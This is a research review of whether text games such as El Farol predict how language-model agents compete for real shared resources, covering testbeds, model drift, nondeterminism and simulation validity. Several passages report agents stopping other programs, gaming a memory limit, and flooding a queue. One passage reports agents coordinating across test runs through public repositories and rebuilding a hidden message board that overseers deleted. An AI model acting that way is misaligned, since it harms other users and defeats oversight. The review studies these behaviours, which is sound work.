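In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 programming tasks at once on a computer with only 4 GB of memory. Eleven failed because the tasks competed for memory. When a scheduler delayed commands until there was enough memory, all 75 succeeded and the batch finished slightly sooner. The agents needed no information about one another, because a delayed command looked to them like a slow one.

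Without the scheduler, memory use averaged only 15%, excluding failed tasks, so the failures probably came from short peaks that happened to coincide. A game in which every player takes exactly one place can't represent this, because one agent's needs can vary tenfold during a task. The result does agree with Ezaki and colleagues' two-server experiments that spreading requests out can help even when total demand stays the same. Zou and colleagues also warn that agents may keep retrying after a failure they don't understand, but they give no count of such retries.

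Agents that share a machine may also take resources that are already in use. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 conflicts, most of them over real locks, network ports, disk space or memory. In each conflict, a program was already using the resource when an agent received a task that needed it. In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its task and the existing program failed. The rate was only 13.9% when the two could have shared the resource at reduced speed, the type of conflict most like a crowded server.

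The El Farol game would have missed this behaviour because a player who arrives at a full bar can't throw anyone out. The behaviour also isn't possible on every real service. These agents had permission to stop other programs on the machine, whereas a customer of an online database normally can't cancel another customer's queries. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen.

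They also report that the same model made different decisions about interfering under two scaffolds in 17.9% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a scaffold effect than it appears, because most cases had only one run per scaffold. A model that interferes with probability 0.1 on each run would make different decisions in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of repeated pairs, even with the same scaffold.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the most extreme overload. Agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote small background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic doesn't say how many agents took part or whether the bandwidth limit was physical or set by code.

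Text games correctly suggest that uncoordinated agents can overload such a system, but they would underestimate the load by several orders of magnitude. A player in El Farol makes at most one request per round, whereas here an agent's single decision to write a program could produce 108,000 requests an hour.

Anthropic also found that agents acted alike on real virtual machines with a shared code repository. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, with the same name. Copies of a model similarly struggle to choose different cities in the text games. Anthropic expects more variety among deployed agents because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

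*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the fullest test of real scarcity so far. Ten agents, each running on a different model, spent up to six days training language models on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs. Each agent could hold up to 16 GPUs at a time, so together they could ask for 160. Each had a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls.

The agents ran 5,391 jobs, and one job waited in the queue for almost 31 hours. Yet they used only 6,905 GPU-hours, about three-quarters of the 9,216 that 64 GPUs could supply in six days. One agent stopped after 12 hours with 981 of its GPU-hours unused.

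Some GPUs sat idle because agents had reserved too much of the ordinary memory on those machines. Every job reserved some of this memory along with its GPUs, and it cost the agents nothing. On one machine, an agent's four small jobs reserved so much memory that four GPUs sat unused and another agent's job couldn't start. In one day, eight agents requested more than 64 GB of memory per GPU for 427 jobs. Huang and colleagues then limited jobs to 64 GB per GPU. A minute later, one agent changed its evaluation jobs from one GPU and 80 GB of memory to two GPUs and 120 GB in total, which satisfied the new rule but doubled the number of GPUs each job occupied.

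A text game about this cluster would almost certainly have modeled GPUs, the resource with a budget. It might have predicted the queues, but not the shortage of free memory or the way the new limit pushed demand back onto GPUs. Ezaki and colleagues' agents also left capacity unused, but because they crowded onto one server.

### Money and outside users

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) added real money and goods. Agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees in an office marketplace and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The scarcity was real because there was only one of each snowboard or bicycle, but the agents competed for goods rather than for a service's capacity.

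Personas made a large difference in Mori and Johnson's bar game. In the marketplace, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices after allowing for the sellers' higher asking prices. Although the bar personas were closer to direct orders, the marketplace result is a reason not to assume that personas matter as much in richer tasks.

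*Project Deal* was nearly a paired experiment on the effect of real stakes. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In that market and one other, every agent used the same model, so the two differed only in whether people would exchange the goods. But Anthropic didn't reveal which market was real until the end. If the agents didn't know either, any difference between the two markets would be due to chance, not real money.

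Outside users, whom an agent's owner doesn't control, can add load to a shared resource. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester who did not own the agents sent one of them about ten emails, each with an attachment of roughly 10 MB, until the mail server stopped working. The server's limit was real, but a person created the load, so the case provides little evidence about how agents crowd one another. El Farol has no outsiders, so it would not have predicted this failure.

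Text games can include people too. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 agents and 5 people in their two-road traffic game, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. No one has tested whether people would do as well when sharing a real service with agents.

### The missing paired experiment

Ezaki and colleagues' two-server task would be a good basis for a paired experiment because the text half has already been run. In the version without a failure, every group of 16 agents needed 36 requests to finish its jobs when the agents could see how many requests each server had received. When they couldn't, groups needed about 29. The text game therefore predicts that showing agents these counts will increase requests by about 24%.

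For the live half, researchers would give the same 16 agents a real job, such as converting a file, and run two small servers to do the work. A rate limiter would let server A accept six jobs a minute and server B two, the same numbers they process per round in the game. The model versions and the information about the servers would also stay the same. Researchers would publish the text game's predictions, with margins of error, before starting the live runs.

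The live runs should take place with and without the scaffold's automatic retries, because retries could reverse the result. If code keeps resending refused jobs to A, the models never get to choose B. All 16 jobs could then finish at A in three minutes while B stays idle, and the number of requests would depend on the retry timer, whether or not anyone published the counts.

In a second part of the experiment, A would fail for two minutes and then recover while its status page still listed it as down. In one of Ezaki and colleagues' text versions, agents tried the recovered server in none of 1,152 decisions when the prompt didn't explain that recovery was possible. With a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report, 58% of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it. On a live service, automatic retries might reach the recovered server without the model deciding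 to try it. The text game would then overestimate the recovery time.

| What to log | How to measure it | What the text game predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Count every request that reaches a server, with its job number | 36 per group with request counts visible, about 29 without |
| Waits | Time each gap between a refusal and the next attempt | Nothing, because its rounds have no duration |
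| Retries by code and by the model | Have the scaffold mark automatic resends; count any other new call for the same job as the model's | Only retries by the model |
| Correlation between agents | Count requests to each server in short, fixed intervals and compare their variance with that of independent agents | With request counts visible, all waiting agents choose the same server |
| Recovery time | Measure from A's return until jobs wait no longer than before the failure | Slower recovery if the prompt doesn't say that A can recover |

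The text game and the test on real servers should also include the same random failures. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) ties each random failure in its simulator for groups of agents to a task and an attempt number, so it tests every scheduling strategy against the same failures. Researchers could use one such list of failures for both the game and the servers.

If the text and live halves disagreed, an intermediate version would help find the cause. Agents would still answer "A" or "B" to the text prompt, but a script would send each answer to the real servers as a request. If this version behaved like the text game, the difference would probably come from the agents' tools and scaffold. If it behaved like the live half, real delays and refusals would be the likelier cause.

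### The limits of testbeds

Repeating testbed runs takes a lot of compute. Running 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* once, with teams of Opus 5 agents that could communicate, uses about 3.4 billion tokens, so running them twenty times would use about 68 billion. The six-day stage of *RSI Arena* ran only once, so nobody knows whether another run would have produced the same memory shortage.

Agents that share a service affect one another, so each group counts as one observation, and adding agents to a group doesn't increase the sample size. Ezaki and colleagues' 12 groups all behaved identically when they could see the request counts, but that result is still compatible with a different outcome in up to 22% of groups.

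In most of these tests, a single organisation also controls every agent. *RSI Arena* used ten models, but one team wrote the instructions and the scaffold, and most of the agents started together. Reid and colleagues' guidance on staged testing assumes one organisation controls all the agents. Researchers could approximate a deployed population better by inviting several teams to build their own agents for the same service without seeing one another's prompts or code.

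Agents can also escape from a testbed and burden services whose operators never agreed to take part. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs of a cybersecurity test. Such coordination also makes the statistics unreliable, because runs that exchange information aren't independent. Clearing the environment between runs may not prevent it. OpenAI unknowingly deleted a hidden message board that its agents had set up during testing, and the agents later rebuilt it.

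An experiment designed to provoke floods of retries should therefore have no route to the open internet. The agents in *RSI Arena* did have internet access, and removing it rules out some realistic tasks, but researchers can provide local copies of the websites and databases the agents need. The model provider is also an outside service. If 16 agents exceed its rate limit, the experiment has a second, unplanned shortage, like the one Agyemang and colleagues encountered with 11 agents on one account. Researchers could avoid burdening the provider by running the model on their own machines, if those machines can serve all the agents at once.

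## How long does a finding stay true as models change?

Any experiment with language models, in a text game or on a real server, measures particular versions of those models. When a developer updates or replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's behaviour can change, which is called version drift. An accurate result may then describe a system that nobody runs any more. A separate problem is nondeterminism, where the same version can give different answers to the same prompt. One run of a game may therefore differ a lot from the next, which makes a result less certain from the start.

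### Six models, ten months later

Mori and Johnson published their bar experiment in February 2026. By early December, apparently none of its six models was still available through the developers' standard interfaces.

| Model | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic retired it on 20 April |
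| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic retired it on 30 November |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Since 1 December, Google has sent its requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Since 1 December, Google has sent its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a copy of Google's announcements in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included the company's two models, which is consistent with their having been shut down.

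Researchers may still have a few other ways to use a retired model. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Cloud companies that resell Claude set their own retirement dates, although Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave Claude 3 Haiku only until 23 August. A customer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, mentions a period of "Extended Lifecycle Access" for that model from October. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them. It keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models public again one day.

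Google's redirection is worse for research than Anthropic's error message. A request to a retired Claude model fails, so the researcher knows something is wrong. A request to Gemini 2.5 Pro may return an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a script that doesn't check which model answered would save it under the old name. Some old scripts will fail anyway, because the newer models don't accept all the old settings.

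Providers can also redirect requests from one model to another quickly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash by 8 October, eight weeks later (Google, 2026). On 18 September, Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, but on 2 November it announced their redirection.

Johnson's seven-agent game is the easiest experiment to repeat because it ran on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. However, these models are also the least like those in deployment, and hardly anyone would build an agent on them today.

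Redirection affects deployed agents too, and it can change many of them on the same day without any decision by their operators. From 15 December, requests to Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, which may reason for longer on complex tasks. Releasebot's copy of the notice advises developers to check their timeouts first. If a scaffold times out after 60 seconds and the new model needs 70, the scaffold may resend the request, which would increase the provider's load even though no agent has chosen to do more work. Running a bar game on both models would not show this increase.

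### The same task on successive versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known early study of drift. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in the test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. With composite numbers added, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

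The criticism is right about mathematical ability, but it makes the result more relevant to crowding, because an update had reversed the model's default answer to a yes-or-no question. If an update similarly reversed a model's default choice between Go and Stay, the overload rate could fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero with no change in how well the model reasons.

Later studies ran economic games on several generations of models. Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) found that successive GPT models followed textbook rules of rational choice increasingly closely, according to the summary in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared providers as well as generations. According to Teo, that study ran 25 models through 38 games, and cooperation varied 48-fold between models. A finding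 about how competitively models play is therefore more likely to hold after a model update than one about how much they cooperate.

An update can change a model's behaviour without making the model larger. In Teo's public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models, size had no clear effect on first-round contributions (a coefficient of −0.010, with a standard error of 0.007). Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had a much larger effect (0.120, with the same standard error). Developers can revise this training between versions and keep the model the same size.

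None of the five main resource-competition experiments includes a rerun on later versions of its models. The clearest comparison of older and newer models in a realistic setting comes from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity replays, in which newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. A forecast of the newer models' behaviour based on Mythos 5 would have been badly wrong within a few months.

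### Why identical prompts get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

It often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again after rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A large model computes enormous numbers of such sums, and their order depends on the type of chip and on how the software divides up the work.

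A model's response to the same prompt can depend on how many other customers are using the service. Providers save time by processing many requests together in a batch, and the batches are larger when the service is busy. A larger batch may lead the software to add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can determine which one ranks first. One different word early in a model's reasoning can then lead to a different decision.

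Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After they rewrote the calculations to run in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

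Researchers who run open-weight models can use this fix, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider. Some providers are also phasing out the temperature setting. Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and earlier versions reject any non-default value for Claude 4.7 and later models. Google deprecated the setting in July. Mori and Johnson used a temperature of 0.7 in some runs. Nobody can repeat that condition exactly on Anthropic's newest models, although older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 still accept the setting through earlier versions of the interface.

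A product may also route each request to one of several models, as GitHub's Copilot does on its "Auto" setting, so two identical requests can reach different models.

### One changed move

A changed answer to a single question affects one data point, but in a repeated game it also changes the history that the agents read in later rounds. In El Farol, if one player goes instead of staying home, the attendance figure rises by one, and every player sees that figure in the next prompt.

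Suppose that between two runs with identical settings, each decision has a 1% chance of coming out differently for purely numerical reasons. A game with four players and 100 rounds contains 400 decisions. The chance that none of them changes is

$$0.99^{400}\approx 1.8\%,$$

and the first difference appears after about 25 rounds on average. Even with a chance of 0.1% per decision, a third of reruns would diverge at some point.

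Less of the disturbance spreads in the minority game because players see only which side won, not the margin. One changed choice alters the winning side only if the other ten players are split five against five, which happens in about 25% of rounds if they choose by coin flip. In other rounds, the change affects only that player's own record.

Runs can diverge without changing the average result. Teo compared models with parameters stored in 4-bit and 8-bit form, a much coarser change than adding numbers in a different order. None of the four measures of behaviour in the public goods game differed detectably. This suggests that small numerical differences mostly change individual runs rather than the average, although Teo tested only one family of models in one repeated game.

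The average is harder to estimate if a game can settle into several lasting patterns, as Mori and Johnson's four-player bar game can. Chance in an early round might determine whether a group overloads the bar every time or never, so a single run reveals very little about the average, however many rounds it contains.

### How many observations does an experiment contain?

Mori and Johnson's 43 runs produced 154 agents, but agents in the same run reacted to one another, so they aren't 154 independent observations. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering reduces the useful sample:

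$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here n is the number of agents, m is the average number of agents per run (154/43 ≈ 3.6), and ρ is the correlation between two agents in the same run on whatever the researchers measure. The denominator has the same form as the correlation factor in the variance of total demand. Nobody has published ρ for this experiment, so the values in the table are illustrative.

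| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 154 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 122 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 67 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 43 |

The correlation probably differs between measures. Overload contribution should be positively correlated, because an agent can contribute to an overload only when others go too. The share of rounds in which an agent goes could be negatively correlated, since one agent that always goes gives the others a reason to stay away. With a correlation of −0.2, the effective sample for that measure would be more than 300.

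Correcting for dependence between agents can change whether a result counts as statistically significant. Mori and Johnson tested whether an agent's persona was related to its type of behaviour and got a χ² statistic of 40.4, above the 18.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. They warn that the true significance is much weaker because the agents are not independent. Dividing 40.4 by a design effect of 2.3 gives about 17.6, just below the threshold. This adjustment is rough, and the relationship is still plausible because the personas came close to telling agents whether to go.

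The sample size for the overload rate is the number of runs, not the number of agents, because a whole group either overloads the bar or doesn't. The four-player games with large models involved 20 agents, or five runs, so if the 72.5% overload figure comes from those games, its sample size is five. The figure also covers only three large models, and more runs of the same three would not reduce the uncertainty about the next version.

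Rounds within a run aren't independent either. Mori and Johnson treated 100 rounds as independent when they compared the risk-averse group's 25% overload rate with the baseline. If overloads in neighbouring rounds had a correlation of 0.5, and that correlation halved with each additional round between them, 100 rounds would contain about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the bar instead alternated between full and empty, the estimated overload rate would be more precise than the formula for independent rounds implies.

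The minority game has the same shortage of runs. Chong and colleagues ran only two games with six Gemini 3.1 Pro agents among the 11 players, and the Pro agents trailed the others by 0.25 and 0.41 points a round. A standard 95% interval from those two results puts the Pro agents anywhere from 1.35 points a round behind the others to 0.69 ahead. That interval is too wide because it ignores the 50 rounds analysed in each game. Still, the best reason to believe the six were at a disadvantage is that six agents making the same choice would be a majority of the 11 and so would lose the round.

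### Findings that could outlast a version

A result that follows from a game's structure holds for every model that meets its assumptions. Chong and colleagues derived one about how many agents can share a better model before its advantage disappears. Suppose that the weaker agents favour one side and choose it with probability 1/2 + ε, while each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. The weaker agents then lean towards their side by 2ε on average, and the stronger ones lean away from it by 2q − 1. If the stronger agents make up a share f of a large population, the two leans cancel when

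$$(1-f)\,2\epsilon=f\,(2q-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f^*=\frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon+2q-1}.$$

When the share of stronger agents is below f\*, they tend to be in the minority and win, but above it they tend to form the majority and lose that advantage. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which gives a threshold of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The measured advantage disappeared at 0.13, but this close match is limited evidence because, with so few runs, the prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25.

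A new model changes ε and q but not the formula. If the stronger model's q rose to 0.9 while the weaker agents stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.09, so the better model would lose its advantage sooner. The direction of this effect should stay the same as long as the stronger agents all apply the same rule. Whether they do has to be tested, and a model update can change the answer. In Ezaki and colleagues' two-server task, private random numbers led copies of GPT-6.1 Sol to spread out but had no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5.

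Findings that hold across model families are the next most likely to last, since a habit shared by several companies' models is less likely to come from one company's training. Affonso objects that earlier studies typically tested three to seven models from one or two providers, so they couldn't separate shared habits from the effects of one provider's training. In the evidence on crowding, the best candidate for a lasting finding is that copies of a model struggle to choose differently from one another. This happened when copies of 16 models named cities, and again with all five models in the two-server task, although the five didn't all favour the same server.

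Trends in how behavior changes with capability would be the most useful findings for forecasting, because they could be extended to models that don't exist yet, but they have the weakest support. Successive generations differ in training as well as ability, so a trend may stop when a company changes its training methods. Results for existing models also conflict. Teo cites work suggesting that more capable models play more predictably, but in Teo's own experiment the spread of first-round contributions grew with model size. Those models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may reverse in larger ones.

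More rational models wouldn't necessarily overload the bar less often. In Mori and Johnson's four-player game, perfectly rational selfish players who all had the same probability of going would still overload it in about 57% of rounds. A more worrying finding, which Chong and colleagues attribute to Ross and colleagues, is that different models' actions become more correlated as the models become more capable. If this also holds in congestion games, mixing several companies' models would protect less against surges as those models improve.

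Researchers could test such trends by running old and new versions side by side before the old ones disappear. OpenAI similarly advises customers to send the same representative requests to both models before switching. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is enough time to repeat a small game many times. Takata and colleagues' experiment with 20 GPT-4o agents is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Researchers could also include an open-weight model in every round of tests as a fixed point of comparison, because its weights stay the same while the hosted models change.

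## When have simulations of this kind predicted the real world?

Nobody has yet compared a forecast from a resource-competition game with what a deployed agent population later did. Two neighbouring fields have a longer record. Social scientists use language models as substitutes for people and can check the results against real people. Some economists have simulated pricing algorithms, and others have studied petrol stations that appear to have adopted pricing software.

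### Language models as stand-ins for people

The most impressive success comes from Manning and Horton, who compared the choices of their GPT-4o agents with those of people in a random sample of newly generated games. They had tuned the agents on an existing game in which two players each request an amount of money from 11 to 20, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. They searched for the mixture of instructions about strategic reasoning that brought the agents' choices closest to a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then checked this mixture on variants of that game and settled on it months before the new games existed.

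In the average new game, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special instructions. They gave those choices 1.38 times as much probability as the games' equilibria did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning. If plain GPT-4o gave a 10% chance to the amount a person requested, an agent with this advantage would give it about 15%, which is an improvement but still leaves most of the behaviour unpredicted. The people also played each game without having seen it before, so we can't infer from this result how a group behaves in the fiftieth round of El Farol.

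Broader comparisons have been less favorable. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* reran 12 published human studies, using ten models to simulate the participants and four ways of describing them. The best combination of model and description matched the human results on whether an effect existed, and in which direction, in roughly 59% of tests. Agreement on the size of effects was much lower, with a best score of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what unrelated numbers would give. Many of the models were small, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might score higher.

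*This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of how researchers validate such simulations, cites a comparison with 156 psychology and management studies. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for one model, a significant result in the simulation would be no evidence that people show the effect, because the simulation would produce one about as often whether or not they do. The two maximums may come from different models, and some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, a high replication rate is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate unless the false-positive rate is also known.

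According to the review, many researchers check a model against people in one setting and then trust it in similar settings. The review considers this useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, because the check can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting. Other researchers simulate first and use the results to choose which experiments to run on people. The claim that AI agents will overload infrastructure has had neither kind of check, since researchers have based the forecast directly on game results.

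The third approach, statistical calibration, combines many simulated results with a few real ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{average of all simulated results}+\text{average of (real − simulated) where both exist}.$$

This could work for agents too. Suppose a text game gives an average overload rate of 40% across 1,000 set-ups, and researchers build a random 25 of them on real servers. If the real rates average 15 points lower than the simulated rates for the same set-ups, the calibrated estimate is 25%. If the gap between real and simulated rates has a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. Using only the 25 real results would give a standard error of 6 points if the real rates have a standard deviation of 30. The simulation therefore helps only if this gap varies less than the real rates do, and researchers still have to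 run the 25 real tests.

### A correct average from the wrong mechanism

Manning and Horton give an example of how a good match to human data can mislead. Suppose people who are given $20 to share with a stranger offer between $6 and $9. A model told to "randomly offer between $6 and $9" will match them perfectly, but the instruction is useless when there is only $5 to share. A model told that it is self-interested but fair might match the $20 offers equally well and still make sense in the $5 game, but data from the $20 game can't distinguish the two instructions.

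The same problem arises in groups. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an earlier human experiment in which hundreds of players in a network each played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. They tried nine open-weight models and chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to that of people. Cooperation among the Llama agents fell after the first rounds and then levelled off, as it had among the people. Part of this match results from how the researchers chose the model.

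Individual players were much less alike than the averages. The table gives the mean share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. Players kept the same neighbours throughout in the fixed networks and got new ones every round in the reshuffled networks.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
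| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven number of neighbours, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven number of neighbours, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

On the fixed grid, people varied more than twice as much as the agents. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group's fluctuations on the fixed networks more like those of human groups, but it didn't correct how the remaining agents made decisions.

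Using the agents to predict the effect of reshuffling the uneven network would have given the wrong direction. The last two rows show that reshuffling lowered cooperation among people by 8.3 points but raised it among the agents by 4.7. Comparing the averages one network at a time would not have revealed this, because the agents' average in the last row is only four points from people's. The simulated figures seem to come from a single run per network, so the reversal could be partly luck.

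In a simulation of crowding, a wrong mechanism can stay hidden until capacity runs short. Suppose that 100 agents share a service with 80 places, and each agent has a 50% chance of requesting a place each round. Suppose also that the simulated agents, unlike the real ones, drop to a 20% chance after a crowded round. Demand averages 50 and practically never exceeds 80, so while there are 80 places, the wrong rule almost never applies and the simulation matches the real service.

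If a fault then cuts capacity to 40, the real agents overload the service in about 97% of rounds. The simulated agents overload it in about 49%, because a quiet round follows nearly every crowded one. Years of data from normal operation would not have exposed the error. Researchers can find it only by watching how agents react to a shortage, during an outage or in a deliberate test.

### Simulated sellers and German petrol stations

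Pricing is the closest precedent for the agent games, because economists could compare simulated algorithms with software that companies seem to have used. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two competing firms that let a simple learning program set their prices. In each period, a program saw both firms' previous prices and chose its next price from 15 options. It kept a running estimate of the long-term profit from each option and usually chose the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried a price at random. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

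Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how far profits rose from the competitive level, $\pi^N$, towards the level of a monopoly, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

Across the learning settings they tried, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. With four firms it was still 56%.

Calvano and colleagues looked for evidence beyond high profits, because programs can also charge too much by mistake. In an earlier simulation by other researchers, algorithms raised prices even more when they had no memory of past prices and so couldn't have been punishing each other for price cuts. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined what happened after one program cut its price. Its rival cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, profits stayed near the competitive level, as expected if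 punishment keeps prices high.

They also acknowledge several limits. The market was highly simplified, and the competing firms used the same kind of program. Learning took about 850,000 periods at typical settings, which is more than eight years if a period lasts five minutes. The cooperation was specific to each pair. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered much faster than the programs had first learned.

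Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records for every station from 2016 to 2018 but no list of the stations that used the software. They therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test.

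Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as better management. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for a decision by its headquarters, which should not depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 9%. Stations without a competitor in their postcode showed no significant increase. In areas with two stations, margins rose by about 38% if both had adopted and did not rise if only one had.

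The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly. Margins rose where competing stations both seemed to use algorithms, and these stations became more likely to immediately answer a rival's price cut with their own. There was no effect at stations without local competitors, which also fits the simulation, because better demand forecasting alone should have helped those stations too.

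The simulation could not have predicted the size of the increase, because its Δ is a share of the distance between competition and monopoly in an invented market, and 85% of that distance cannot be converted into a 38% rise at a petrol station. The real figure is also uncertain. A 2020 working paper listed under Assad put the increase at 28% where both stations adopted. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarized the version that a journal had accepted and put the increase at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations. In that version, the average effect of adoption had grown from 9% to 15%, and the share of stations counted as adopters had fallen to about 20%, after a change in the signs used to detect the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) gives 28% for the published study. The direction of the effect stayed the same through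 all these revisions, and the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), again found that margins rose only if all the stations in a small market had adopted.

The simulation also could not have predicted when margins would rise. In Germany, they began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Learning in the simulation took 850,000 periods, which would be about 230 years for a station that changed its price ten times a day. This doesn't contradict the German result, because prices in the simulation started to rise well before learning was complete, and commercial software starts by training on past data.

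The main objection to the German study is that the researchers never saw the software. They can't tell whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If they did, the supplier's program might have coordinated prices without any learned punishment. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) describes another way prices can rise. A firm that hands pricing to an algorithm commits to a strategy until the next update, and this commitment alone can push prices above the competitive level. The year-long delay fits learning better than commitment, but the evidence is indirect. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, classed an early version of the study as "weak positive".

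Calling this a prediction is also generous, because the German margins had already risen by the time Calvano and colleagues published, and Assad and colleagues knew the simulation results when they chose what to look for. According to Clark and Ershov, theorists had found that pricing algorithms could either strengthen or weaken competition, depending on the design. The simulation looks like a successful prediction partly because people now compare it, rather than the other models, with the German data. However, the simulation was built without the German data, so the agreement can't be the result of fitting.

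### The condition for carrying a result over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when a result from one population applies to another. In one of their examples, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the researchers can take the effect at each age in Los Angeles and weight it by how common that age is in New York. For any condition z, the effect in the target is then

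$$E^*=\sum_z E(z)\,w^*(z),$$

where E(z) is the effect that the experiment measured when the condition had the value z, and w\*(z) is the share of the target population with that value.

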